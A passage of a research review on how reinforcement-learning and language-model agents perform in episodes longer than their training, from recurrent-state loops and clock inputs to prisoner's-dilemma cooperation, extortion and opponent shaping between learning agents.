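| Network with gates that also depend on its state | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last network is a simplified relative of the GRU. When Chung and colleagues disturbed the states at step 20, the two nonlinear networks reduced the disturbance by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. These are the best results from several runs and settings, so they don't show how the networks usually perform. Still, the nonlinear networks lasted for almost 17 times their training length, which makes a tenfold extension in the lever game less surprising.

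But nonlinear recurrence alone is not enough for a network to work past its training length. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that apply the same block of layers once for each event in a sequence. The networks had to track five coloured balls as their owners swapped them in pairs. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, they tracked every ball correctly in 90.6 per cent of tests with 11 to 19 swaps, but in only 4.6 per cent with 20 to 40 and almost none with 40 to 80. A larger version reached 35.1 per cent at 20 to 40 swaps and also failed on longer sequences.

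When these networks also received each event's absolute position in the sequence, their accuracy at 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6 to 18.0 per cent, although it was perfect at the training lengths with or without this input. In larger networks, position numbers that restarted after a fixed number of events worked best on average. These results support the earlier doubt about the form in which the lever-game agents received the time step.

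*PAR* (2026), a study of similar looped networks, identifies drift in the state as one of two main reasons for such failures. It rescales the state after each repetition to the size it had after the first. Without this rescaling, networks trained to report their progress at every repetition worked only slightly beyond the training length.

### Does the partner's pattern keep the state on familiar ground?

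The lever game's repetition may also have protected the agents. Once an agent knows its partner's order, it keeps pulling the same five levers in that order and scores every time. If it receives only its position in the cycle, all its inputs then repeat every five steps. If the network's state settles into the same five-step cycle, it could run for 500 steps without entering a state that it hadn't already reached by step 50. This would explain the stable result, but it is an inference, because Charakorn and colleagues report the agents' rewards and not their recurrent states.

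*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. Li and colleagues used the method of Duan and colleagues to train agents to solve mazes and simple video games. Each agent played several rounds of the same maze or level, and its memory was not reset between rounds. The agents used GRUs, simpler recurrent networks or Mamba. Once an agent had worked out what to do, its recurrent state followed a closed loop, returning to almost exactly the same values in every round. When Li and colleagues disturbed the state, it usually returned to the loop quickly.

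They also prove a theorem that fits the lever game well. Suppose the inputs repeat every T steps, and each step multiplies the distance between any two possible states by at most a fixed λ below 1. Then there is exactly one loop of length T, and each cycle multiplies the state's distance from that loop by at most λ^T. With λ = 0.9, for example, an agent that knew its partner's order by step 20 would have lost about 96 per cent of its step-20 distance from the loop by step 50.

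It is less certain whether trained agents meet the theorem's condition. Li and colleagues checked it for a GRU agent in a maze, but their approximation ignores the inputs and treats time as continuous, so the test is weaker than the theorem requires. They also disturbed the agent's states and observed directly that the states converged again, which is better evidence.

A stable loop can also produce the wrong actions. Li and colleagues started networks from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed them the observations from a successful run. Most of the resulting stable loops would have produced wrong actions. In the lever game, an agent could settle into a loop with four correct levers and one wrong one. It would then earn 0.8 points per step for the rest of the episode, and its reward curve would be flat.

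The argument also depends on the inputs repeating. In two games with moving enemies or prey, the agents' states took much longer to recover from a disturbance. Li and colleagues attribute this to less regular observations. A partner who reacts to the agent could have a similar effect.

The speaker-listener game has no loop either, because its signals come in random order. Its agents' states may still stay within the range seen in training, since the same five signals recur with fixed meanings. But the listener has to remember each meaning until its signal returns, so it can't simply let old information fade. The stable 500-step run suggests that the network remembered the meanings, but doesn't show how.

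What the agent has to remember also matters. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that a meta-reinforcement-learning agent's recurrent state works as a belief about which task it is in. When they erased an agent's memory between rounds but then told it the task, it behaved like an ordinary agent, both on a two-armed slot machine and in a corridor with a goal at one end. Each experiment had only two possible tasks, and neither went past the training length.

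If Alver and Precup are right, an agent's state should settle when its belief does. With a scripted partner in the lever game, that can happen by step 20. With a partner who sometimes makes mistakes, the belief can keep changing for much longer. For the ideal observer described earlier, each observation doubled the odds in favour of the true type, so the natural logarithm of those odds is about 35 after 50 observations and 347 after 500. A linear memory that stored this number would go far beyond its training range. In a GRU, the stored value would have to level off, and training on 50-step episodes doesn't teach the network where that should happen.

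The slow partner who pulls a lever every fifth step would be a harder test for the same reason. A player who needs four cycles to find the order would still be learning at step 100, so its state after step 50 would combine evidence in ways that never arose in training. The loop can form only once the player has found the order. The argument therefore explains stability with the partners Charakorn and colleagues used, but it gives little reason to expect stability with slower ones.

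Researchers could test the loop explanation with the original agents. They would record the 128 numbers in the recurrent state at every step of many 50-step episodes, then do the same in 500-step episodes. For each state after step 50, they would measure the distance to the closest state recorded in the shorter episodes. For comparison, they would measure the same distances for a new set of 50-step episodes. If the explanation is right, the two sets of distances should be about the same in the lever game, and the states at steps 400 and 405 should be nearly identical.

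If the distances were much larger after step 50 but the reward stayed steady, the network would be working well in states it had never reached in training. That would be more impressive, and a better reason to expect success in other games. The researchers could also train and test agents with partners whose pattern takes longer than 50 steps to repeat. Those agents could not complete a loop within a training episode, so a drop in reward after step 50 would suggest that the loop explained the original success.

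### Transformers past their trained context

Agents that use transformers compare the current step with a stored record of earlier ones, instead of carrying a recurrent state that could drift. Past the training length, that record contains more steps, at greater distances, than the network handled in training, which can severely degrade its performance. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) trained language models on sequences of 512 tokens. With rotary encoding, a standard way of representing positions, perplexity rose from 23.5 at the training length to 223.9 at 4,096 tokens and 905.2 at 65,536.

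Models can lose the ability to find earlier information even more suddenly. *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026) tested whether models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens could retrieve an item from earlier in the text. At that length, the correct token typically ranked between second and sixth among the model's predictions. At 3,072 tokens it ranked below 8,000th, and almost every version of the model retrieved nothing. The models' attention had spread much more evenly over the text, so they no longer picked out the relevant part. Changing how the models represented positions did not prevent the collapse, which the paper attributes to training at a single fixed length.

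Other designs keep working further past their training length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) trained models on about 8,000 tokens with a different attention mechanism. The version with rotary position encoding failed at 16,000 tokens. A version with the position encoding from T5, an older model, could still find a single item at 512,000 tokens, but it got worse when it had to tell several items apart or follow a chain of references. An agent built this way might remember one fact about its partner for a very long time but lose track of a more complicated history.

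*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) offers a theoretical parallel to the loop argument. It derives how long training sequences must be for certain one- and two-layer transformers to handle longer ones. The proofs work by showing that the network's output on a long input is close to its output on some shorter input from its training. The required length grows with, among other things, the period of any repeating pattern in how the network uses positions and how far back it has to look. By that standard, a partner who repeats five levers is about as easy to handle as possible, because the last few cycles before step 500 contain the same information as the last few before step 50.

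## Length tests on agents that learn alone

The effect of a longer episode is easier to see in an agent that works alone. Researchers have trained several kinds of solo agent at one episode length and then run them in longer episodes. Some kept working well or improved, but others got worse. Whether performance lasts seems to depend less on the number of extra steps than on how those steps change the agent's input.

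### More time, less success

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) uses a puzzle with a row of 32 cells, each black or white. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule recolours the whole row. Each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. The rule stays the same within an episode but varies between episodes. The agent succeeds, and the episode ends, as soon as the whole row is white.

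Pan trained seven methods in 32-step episodes, with 20 training runs each, and tested them in episodes of 32 and 64 steps. All seven succeeded less often in the longer episodes. The relative fall in success was 4 to 6 per cent with rules from training and 14 to 15 per cent with new rules. In the text, Pan gives the drop as 10–20 per cent, which fits only the new rules. Success rates were very low even in the short episodes. With new rules, the two best methods succeeded in 5.6 per cent of 32-step episodes and 4.8 per cent of 64-step episodes.

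Any fall at all is surprising. If T is the step at which the agent first succeeds, then

$$P(T \le 64) = P(T \le 32) + P(32 < T \le 64)$$

An episode ends when the agent succeeds, so an agent that behaves the same way for the first 32 steps must succeed at least as often when it has 64. Unless the falls in success rate are due to chance, the agents must have played the first 32 steps worse than they did in the shorter episodes.

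The likely reason is that the agent receives, besides the row of cells, a clock input equal to the elapsed time divided by the horizon. At step 16 this input was 0.5 in training, but in a 64-step episode it is 0.25, the value it had at step 8 in training. An agent that had learned to act differently as time ran out would do so at the wrong moment. All seven methods had this input, which would explain why they lost about equally. Pan concludes that the agents learned strategies tied to the horizon, but doesn't test the role of the clock. One could test it by dividing the elapsed time by 32 in both tests. The agents' input would then be the same as in training until step 32, and if the clock is the cause, their success rate should not fall.

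Chance is harder to rule out with the familiar rules, because success fell by only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points and Pan gives no margins of error for the longer episodes. Still, success fell in all 14 comparisons. The table also lists the row's final distance from all white, but this always equals 1 minus the success rate, so it adds no evidence. DreamerV3, the only method with a learned model of the environment, lost about 14 per cent with new rules, like the rest, so the table doesn't support Pan's claim that such methods suffered most from the longer episodes.

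Only one of the seven methods, PEARL, is a meta-reinforcement-learning method, which tries to infer the current rule from recent experience. It succeeded in 4.8 per cent of 32-step episodes with new rules, exactly as often as the same learning algorithm without this ability, so there is little sign that it adapted. Pan also built an agent that keeps an explicit probability for each rule, which succeeded in 20.2 per cent of these episodes. Inferring the rule clearly helps, but the length test didn't include this agent. TAPE is therefore good evidence that longer episodes can hurt performance, but weak evidence about whether they hurt agents that adapt.

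### More rounds of the same task

AdA, the DeepMind agent described earlier, did adapt, even in episodes about twice as long as the longest in its training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the version that worked alone scored higher with more rounds on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks, and it was still improving at 13 rounds. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players both did better with more rounds.

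The longer test was easier on AdA's memory than its length suggests, because AdA had no more history to handle than in training. Its memory covered about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest rounds, which lasted 300 steps each. Six was also the most rounds that AdA had played in training. Thirteen such rounds take 3,900 steps, so by the end the first rounds were no longer in memory. AdA's countdown also kept its meaning, because its readings in the last round, the only one the researchers scored, were the same as in training.

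Longer training episodes helped even when the memory stayed the same length. In the half-hour episodes mentioned earlier, agents trained on up to 24 rounds played 48, so in both experiments the agents kept improving up to about twice the length of their longest training episode. These are only two cases, but they suggest that training length limits how long an agent keeps learning, even when it can handle somewhat longer episodes.

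These results may not apply to the small recurrent networks in the 500-step test. When the DeepMind researchers replaced AdA's transformer with a GRU network of the same total size, the agent could not adapt to these tasks. Adding a mechanism for looking up stored past states recovered most of the lost performance.

A more recent agent was tested further beyond its training length, although its designers don't present this as a length test. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plays several rounds of the same task and keeps some memory between them. On robot-arm tasks and on a simulated runner that has to find the right speed, the agent trained on five rounds and played 25 in the test. A round lasted 500 steps with the robot arm and 100 with the runner, so the longest training episode had 2,500 steps and the longest test had 12,500.

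The runner did well from the first round and stayed steady in later ones. In the simpler robot-arm tasks, success rose quickly over the rounds. The agent had no clock. Najar and colleagues don't compare the agent with one trained on 25 rounds, so it is unclear how much better it could have done.

METTA also limits how much the agent's memory changes in a longer test. The agent's detailed memory resets every round, so it never covers more than one round. Only its collection of round summaries grows. The agent saves one summary at the end of each round and can look up all earlier ones while it plays, so in round 25 it has 24 summaries, compared with at most four in training.

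In another version, even this part stays about the same. The agent merges the summaries into a running average c, which it updates after each round e with the new summary h_e:

$$c_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_{e-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_e$$

The most recent summary has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. The last four make up 94 per cent of the average in round 25, so that average is much like the one in round 5. An agent using this version would also forget an earlier partner within a few rounds, unlike PACE, whose plain average gave equal weight to every round. But it would also lose anything it learned early and didn't encounter again. Najar and colleagues found this version less stable than the lookup version in a maze with rare rewards.

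A longer test would have been most informative in that maze, because the agent gets a reward only at the goal and so has to remember for a long time where it has already searched. But both training and testing there used ten rounds. The tasks also never changed between rounds. Najar and colleagues suggest that a future version could record how recent each summary is, to help the agent deal with changing conditions. Without that record, an agent that looks up summaries has no direct way to tell which ones describe its present partner.

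### A long run with a short memory

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. In training, the model receives a record of steps from some task and has to predict the best action. On a new task, it starts with an empty record, acts on its own predictions and adds the results to the record.

On a slot machine with five arms, it lost about as little reward as standard hand-designed algorithms. But its training records contained up to 500 pulls and its test also lasted 500, so the test did not go beyond the training length.

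The researchers also prove a limit on how much reward the transformer loses. They consider tasks with S possible situations and A possible actions, which the agent plays for K rounds of H steps. Under their assumptions, its average total regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(C\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}\right)$$

C measures how much the test tasks differ from those in training, and the symbol Õ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. The limit grows with the square root of K, so ten times as many rounds raise it only about 3.2 times, and the average regret per round can shrink. However, the proof assumes training records of K × H steps, as long as the whole test, so it guarantees nothing for a run of 5,000 steps after training on 500. It also assumes that the network has learned its training distribution perfectly.

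In another task, Dark Room, the agent looks for a hidden goal on a grid of 100 squares and earns a point for each step it spends at the goal. Lee and colleagues trained the network on records of 100 steps and let it play 40 rounds of 100 steps each, so it acted in the same task for 4,000 steps, 40 times the length of its training records. On average, it found new goals faster than a rival transformer method. But its context, the number of past steps the network can take in at once, was also 100 steps, so it presumably used only part of its history at any time. The researchers also compared it with a recurrent agent of Duan's kind, which had trained on four rounds. They scored that agent after four rounds, so its result is not evidence about longer episodes either.

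*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, distinguishes a task's horizon from a model's context length and from long-term memory, which depends on whether information from one step or session is still available later. A task can have a long horizon even if the agent needs only a short context. In Dark Room, for example, an agent that has found the goal needs to remember only the goal's location. A test of this kind shows that the agent can keep going, but it may never require the network to handle more history than it did in training.

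The transformer also receives no explicit information about when each step in its record happened. This avoids failures caused by unfamiliar position numbers in longer sequences, but it could make old and new evidence hard to tell apart when a partner changes.

### From short problems to longer chains

Language models can face a different problem with length, because one early mistake in a chain of reasoning can make every later step wrong. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested this by joining short mathematics problems into chains, where each problem uses the answer to the one before. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy it determines the length of a letter. The model gets a reward only if the final answer is correct.

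They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. They tested it after every stage on chains of up to eight problems. These are the percentages of chains it solved:

| Training | 2 problems | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
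| Single problems only | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| In stages up to 2 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| In stages up to 3 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| In stages up to 4 | 57.1 | 40.1 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| In stages up to 5 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Chains of 5 only | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

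Training on short chains helped with slightly longer ones. Training up to length 4 raised success at length 5 from 3.6 to 9.2 per cent, and training on length 5 added only 0.6 points more. At lengths 6 to 8 the benefit was small in absolute terms, and even the fully trained model failed at least 96 per cent of the time. It still solved more of these chains than the original model when both had 128 attempts at each, so training did more than raise the frequency of correct answers the original model could already produce.

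Practice on single problems was not enough. The original model solved 82.8 per cent of them, so if its errors were independent, it should have solved 0.828² = 68.5 per cent of chains of two. It solved only 35.1 per cent. Motwani and colleagues describe the probability s_j that everything is still correct after problem j as

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

where p is the reliability on a single problem and σ_j the reliability of whatever else the chain requires at that point, such as keeping track of earlier answers. From their figures, σ₂ was about 0.51 before training and 0.79 after all five stages. The corresponding rise in p was only from 0.83 to 0.86. Most of the improvement on chains of two therefore came from handling the chain better and not from solving each problem better.

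In tasks like this, errors matter far more than they do in the lever game, where an error loses one point and doesn't affect the next step. To complete a chain of five dependent steps half of the time, an agent needs to get each step right about 87 per cent of the time. For 50 steps it needs 98.6 per cent, and for 500 steps 99.86 per cent. An agent that is 98.6 per cent reliable would complete about half of its 50-step chains, but it would complete a 500-step chain only about once in a thousand attempts, even if its reliability never declined.

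Training only on long chains did not work either. The original model solved one in 28 chains of five, so most attempts earned no reward and gave the training algorithm little to learn from. After the training stage at length 4, about one in 11 attempts succeeded. The model trained only on chains of five solved 1.5 per cent of them, fewer than before training. A model trained on a random mixture of all five lengths solved none. Motwani and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the problem, the number of attempts needed for a useful training step grows exponentially with chain length if the model trains only on full-length chains, but only in proportion to length if it trains in stages. Lengthening a cooperative agent's training episodes could run into the same difficulty if its reward comes only at the end.

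H1 doesn't test what happens when the length is unknown, though, because the prompt lists all the problems at the start and the model can count them. The model also gets no feedback as it works, whereas an agent with a partner can often see that something has gone wrong and correct it.

### What the tests have in common

The table below lists the tests from this section and three from earlier sections: Pardo and colleagues' hopper and cube pusher, and Lange and Sprekeler's maze.

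| Task | Training length | Test length | Immediate reward? | Time as an input? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPE | 32 steps | 64 steps | Yes | Share of the episode elapsed | Success fell by 4–6% with familiar rules and 14–15% with new ones |
| AdA | Up to 6 rounds | Up to 13 rounds | Only while the goal is met | Rounds and time remaining | Kept improving |
| AdA, longer training | Up to 24 rounds | Up to 48 rounds | Only while the goal is met | Rounds and time remaining | Kept improving for much longer |
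| METTA, robot arm and runner | 5 rounds | 25 rounds | Yes | No | Steady or improving |
| METTA, maze | 10 rounds | 10 rounds | Only at the goal | No | Not tested past training length |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer, slot machine | Up to 500 pulls | 500 pulls | Yes | No | Not tested past training length |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer, Dark Room | Records of 100 steps | 4,000 steps in 40 rounds | Only at the goal | No | Found new goals, with a 100-step context |
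| H1 | Chains of 1–5 problems | Chains of 6–8 | No, only for the final answer | Length visible from the start | Solved 2–4%, up from 0–1% |
| Hopper | 200 or 300 steps | 1 million steps | Yes | No | Kept hopping |
| Cube pusher | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | Only at each target | No | Reached many more targets than with standard training |
| Lange and Sprekeler's maze | Various | Shorter and longer | Only on reaching a reward | Elapsed time | Reward per step fell as the gap grew |

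How often the agents were rewarded doesn't explain the pattern. TAPE's agents got worse although they had trained with a reward at every step, and AdA kept improving although it was rewarded only while it met its goal.

The clock fits the results better. In both tests where performance clearly fell with length, the longer episode gave the agent clock readings that were unfamiliar or had a different meaning. The agents that did well either had no clock or, like AdA, had one that still counted down to the real end. The clock can't be the whole explanation, because Lange and Sprekeler's agents also did worse in episodes shorter than those in training, where having less time to explore would matter too. The tasks also differ in so many other ways that the comparison can only suggest a cause. Still, the comparison makes the missing detail about the clock in the lever game more important.

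The pattern is similar for memory. AdA, METTA and probably the Decision-Pretrained Transformer limited how much history the network handled at once, and the hopper had no memory. The Mamba language models, by contrast, got worse as their states moved beyond the range reached in training. A designer who can't predict how long a job will last could therefore limit the agent's memory and leave out the clock, but the agent might then lack information it needs later.

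The adaptive agents also had the advantage of regular resets. AdA, METTA and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer all played more rounds of the usual length, so the environment returned to a familiar starting point at least every few hundred steps. Many shared tasks, such as running a kitchen continuously, don't have these resets.

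## When partners' interests differ, the expected end changes behaviour

Most of the agents described so far worked alone or received the same reward as their partner, so they could gain nothing by letting a partner down on the last step. In a mixed-motive game, players benefit from cooperating, but each can gain more by exploiting the other, and a player who does so loses least when the game is about to end. An agent that has learned when episodes end may stop cooperating as the expected end approaches because exploiting its partner earns more reward, even if its memory works perfectly and its partner hasn't changed.

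### A known last round

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets R = 3 points if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds and add up their points. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the further condition that T + S must be less than 2R, so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

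Suppose both players know that the game lasts 50 rounds. In round 50, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round 49, when cooperating can't earn any cooperation in round 50, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to round 48 and so on back to round 1, and each player ends up with 50 points instead of the 150 they would get if both always cooperated. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it applies equally to a game of 500 rounds.

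The argument assumes that both players reason this way and expect each other to. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects, the best plan is to cooperate for 49 rounds and defect only in the last. People often start defecting earlier than that, but not from the first round. According to *SODE* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, human cooperation often collapses near the end of a game of known length, and the first defection comes earlier as players gain experience.

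### A game that might always continue

Now suppose that nobody knows the last round, and that after every round there is a probability d of another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. If neither defects, each expects to earn

$$R + dR + d^2R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-d}$$

A player who defects now gets T in this round and P in every later one, for an expected total of T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

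$$\frac{R}{1-d} \ge T + \frac{dP}{1-d} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round, d, must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 for cooperation to hold. At d = 0.5 a game lasts two rounds on average. In theory, then, two rational players can cooperate in a game that short but not in one that they know will last exactly 500 rounds, because cooperation depends on another round always being likely enough. A job that shows how many items are left doesn't meet this condition, because the players can tell which round will be the last.

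The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing, however large d is.

### A habit learned from 50 rounds

An agent can learn from training when the last round comes, either from a clock or by counting. Suppose it trains in 50-round games with partners who cooperate until it defects. Defecting in round 50 raises its total from 150 to 152, so a perfectly trained agent does it every time. In a 500-round game, the agent defects in round 50 and then has to face the same partner for another 450 rounds. The damage depends on what the two players do next:

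| Behaviour from round 50 onwards | Agent's points in 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| The agent never defects | 1,500 |
| It defects once and then always cooperates, while its partner copies the agent's previous move | 1,499 |
| It defects once, and then each player copies the other's previous move | 1,277 |
| It defects once, and then both defect for ever | 602 |

The agent loses almost nothing if its partner is forgiving and the agent returns to cooperating at once. If both retaliate, they take turns exploiting each other. If neither forgives, the agent loses 898 points because of a habit that earned it 2 in training. The fully cooperative 500-step test couldn't have revealed this problem, since its players shared their reward and the partners never reacted.

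Training may not teach agents to defect in round 50, because gaining 2 points on a total of 150 is a weak incentive. But if both players keep learning, defection in round 50 can spread to earlier rounds. Once partners defect in round 50 whatever the agent does, the agent gains by defecting in round 49. Once they defect in round 49 too, it gains by defecting in round 48.

### Cooperation learned in 100-round games

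Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained GRU agents on iterated prisoner's dilemmas of exactly 100 rounds. They used this length to approximate an endless game, judging it long enough that networks this small would behave the same way in both. Each player earned 1 point per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 2 and its partner lost 1, so the threshold for d is again 0.5.

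The agents played half of their games against each other and half against random simple strategies. Each of these strategies consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they were facing, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

Defecting is usually the best reply to a randomly chosen strategy. For example, if the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, the agent loses 1 point now by cooperating, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by more than 0.5. This is true for one in eight such strategies.

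The agents nevertheless learned to cooperate with each other, both with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with a new method called predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, a network learns to predict how the game will go, and the agent favours actions with better predicted results. Weis and colleagues argue that the agents cooperate because adaptable agents can be extorted, and agents trying to extort each other end up cooperating.

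Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner and find the best reply within a game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, getting it to cooperate while keeping more of the reward for itself. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both during a game and over training. This last result was less reliable with A2C, because some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

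The mathematics of extortion shows why the expected end matters here. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give a formula for a family of extortion strategies first described by Press and Dyson. One member of the family cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner always cooperates, the two earn

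$$\tfrac{5}{7}(1) + \tfrac{2}{7}(2) = 1.29 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{5}{7}(1) + \tfrac{2}{7}(-1) = 0.43$$

points per round. The extorter gets three times as much, but its partner still does better than it would by always defecting, which soon earns nothing. If the partner defects once, it gains 1 point now and loses 2 × 5/7 = 1.43 in the next round. Giving in is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of another round is at least 0.7, compared with 0.5 for fair cooperation. In a last round that it recognises, the partner has no reason to give in at all.

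Two changes to the training made the agents defect. In separate experiments, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of the game which strategy it faced, or that it faced another learning agent, and removed the random strategies. Either way, the agents no longer had to work out who they were playing from the partner's moves, so they had little reason to develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible. Charakorn and colleagues' agents needed varied partners to coordinate with strangers, but these agents needed them even to cooperate with the partners they trained with.

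### Did the agents learn when the game ends?

Backward induction predicts defection in all 100 rounds, so these agents didn't follow it. Weis and colleagues report neither defection in the last round nor any test in games longer than 100 rounds. For the mixed training, their plots of behaviour within a game come from before training had finished, when the agents tried to extort each other in the early rounds and cooperated more later.

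The agents had no clock, but the PPI agents used a recurrent network and learned from nearly 800,000 games, all 100 rounds long, so they could have learned to count the rounds. A strong end effect is still unlikely. The agent compares its actions by simulating the next 15 rounds, so the end can't directly influence its choices before about round 85. The paper doesn't specify whether the simulation stops at round 100. If it continues past that round, the agent chooses its last moves as if the game were going to continue.

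PPI also changes behaviour slowly. Under its formula, each phase of training raises the odds of choosing an action by about 1 per cent for each point it is expected to earn over the alternative. Defecting in the last round earns one more point than cooperating, so even if this effect built up fully over all 30 phases, the odds of defecting there would rise by only about a third. An advantage of 15 points across the simulated rounds would multiply the odds by about 90 over the same 30 phases.

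The A2C agents would be more informative in a longer game because they don't have the 15-round limit and so had more opportunity to learn an end effect. Two of them could play 200 rounds to test whether cooperation drops around round 100 and, if so, whether it recovers.

### Partners that learn between games

Weis and colleagues' work grew out of research on opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence how its partner learns. The agent plays a series of games against the partner without resetting its own memory, while the partner changes its weights after every game. The whole series is one episode in the sense used above.

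Meulemans and colleagues used series of 20 games, each with 10 rounds. Their shaping agents learned to cooperate with each other when they trained with a mixture of ordinary learners and other shaping agents, but they defected when training didn't include the ordinary learners.

Agents trained only against ordinary learners first encouraged their partners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the series. This makes sense if the series ends after 20 games, because a partner's willingness to cooperate is worth nothing after that. In a series of 200 games, an agent that began exploiting its partner at the same point would give the partner 180 more games in which to learn to defect. Meulemans and colleagues don't test a longer series, so it is unclear whether their agents would do this or respond to the partner's behaviour instead.

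An earlier paper does include a length test. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, introduced SHAPER, a recurrent agent that keeps its memory throughout a series. They tested it in grid-world games, including Coin Game, in which players can take each other's coins, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. In the longer tests, the partner went on learning until rewards settled:

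| Game | Games per series in training | Games in the longer test | SHAPER's reward per game, usual and longer test | Partner's reward per game, usual and longer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | About 600 | 5,000 | 4.63 and 5.21 | −3.35 and −4.84 |
| Grid-world prisoner's dilemma | 500 | 1,000 | 22.44 and 21.94 | 21.49 and 22.40 |

(The training length for Coin Game is uncertain because some of the paper's tables of settings seem to have the wrong captions.)

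SHAPER's reward held up well in both games. The paper gives only averages for the longer tests, but nearly 90 per cent of the games in the Coin Game test were played after the training length had passed, so a large drop in reward after that point would have lowered the average. With 16 steps per game, the network ran for about 80,000 steps without a reset, far longer than in Charakorn and colleagues' tests, and the partner was still learning.

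However, Coin Game requires little memory. An agent with no memory did about as well as SHAPER because an agent can often tell what just happened from the positions of the players and coins. In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned more than the agent without memory in the longer test (21.94 against 15.43), but that test was only twice as long as training.

The partner's reward also matters in mixed-motive games, because one player's reward can stay steady while the other player keeps losing. In a fully cooperative game, one reward curve describes both players. In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, play stayed cooperative over a long, stable run, and both players earned about 22 points per game, compared with 5.56 for two ordinary learners. In Coin Game, the run was also stable, but one player kept exploiting the other, who did even worse than in the usual test.

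Language models can learn the same kind of exploitation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small model over series of five 20-round games. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earned 4 points and the other player 0. The shaping agent averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10, although the partner could have earned at least 1 by defecting. The trained pairs performed similarly in games of other lengths. This isn't very surprising, because the partner saw only the previous round's moves and couldn't tell how long the game had lasted.

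### Hiding the end

Experimenters can avoid an end effect by keeping the length of the game secret. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) did this with pairs of language models that could attack each other or do nothing in each period. Any attack ended the game. If neither model attacked, a fixed rule ended it, but the prompt didn't mention the rule, so the models could treat the game as open-ended.

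Hiding a game's length keeps a language model from anticipating the end if the model is new to the game and doesn't learn from one game to the next. An agent that trains on thousands of games of that length can still learn when to expect the end. Nobody told Weis and colleagues' agents that the game had 100 rounds, but they had plenty of opportunity to learn it.

Random endings avoid this problem, even in training, because agents gain nothing by counting rounds. If the probability of another round is constant, the experimenter can also reveal it without revealing when the game will end. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tells its models that there is a 70 per cent chance of another round. With its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is well above the threshold, although games would last only 3.3 rounds on average. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses 99 per cent,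 with a maximum of 500 rounds. Fewer than one game in 100 would reach that maximum, so the limit should have little effect.

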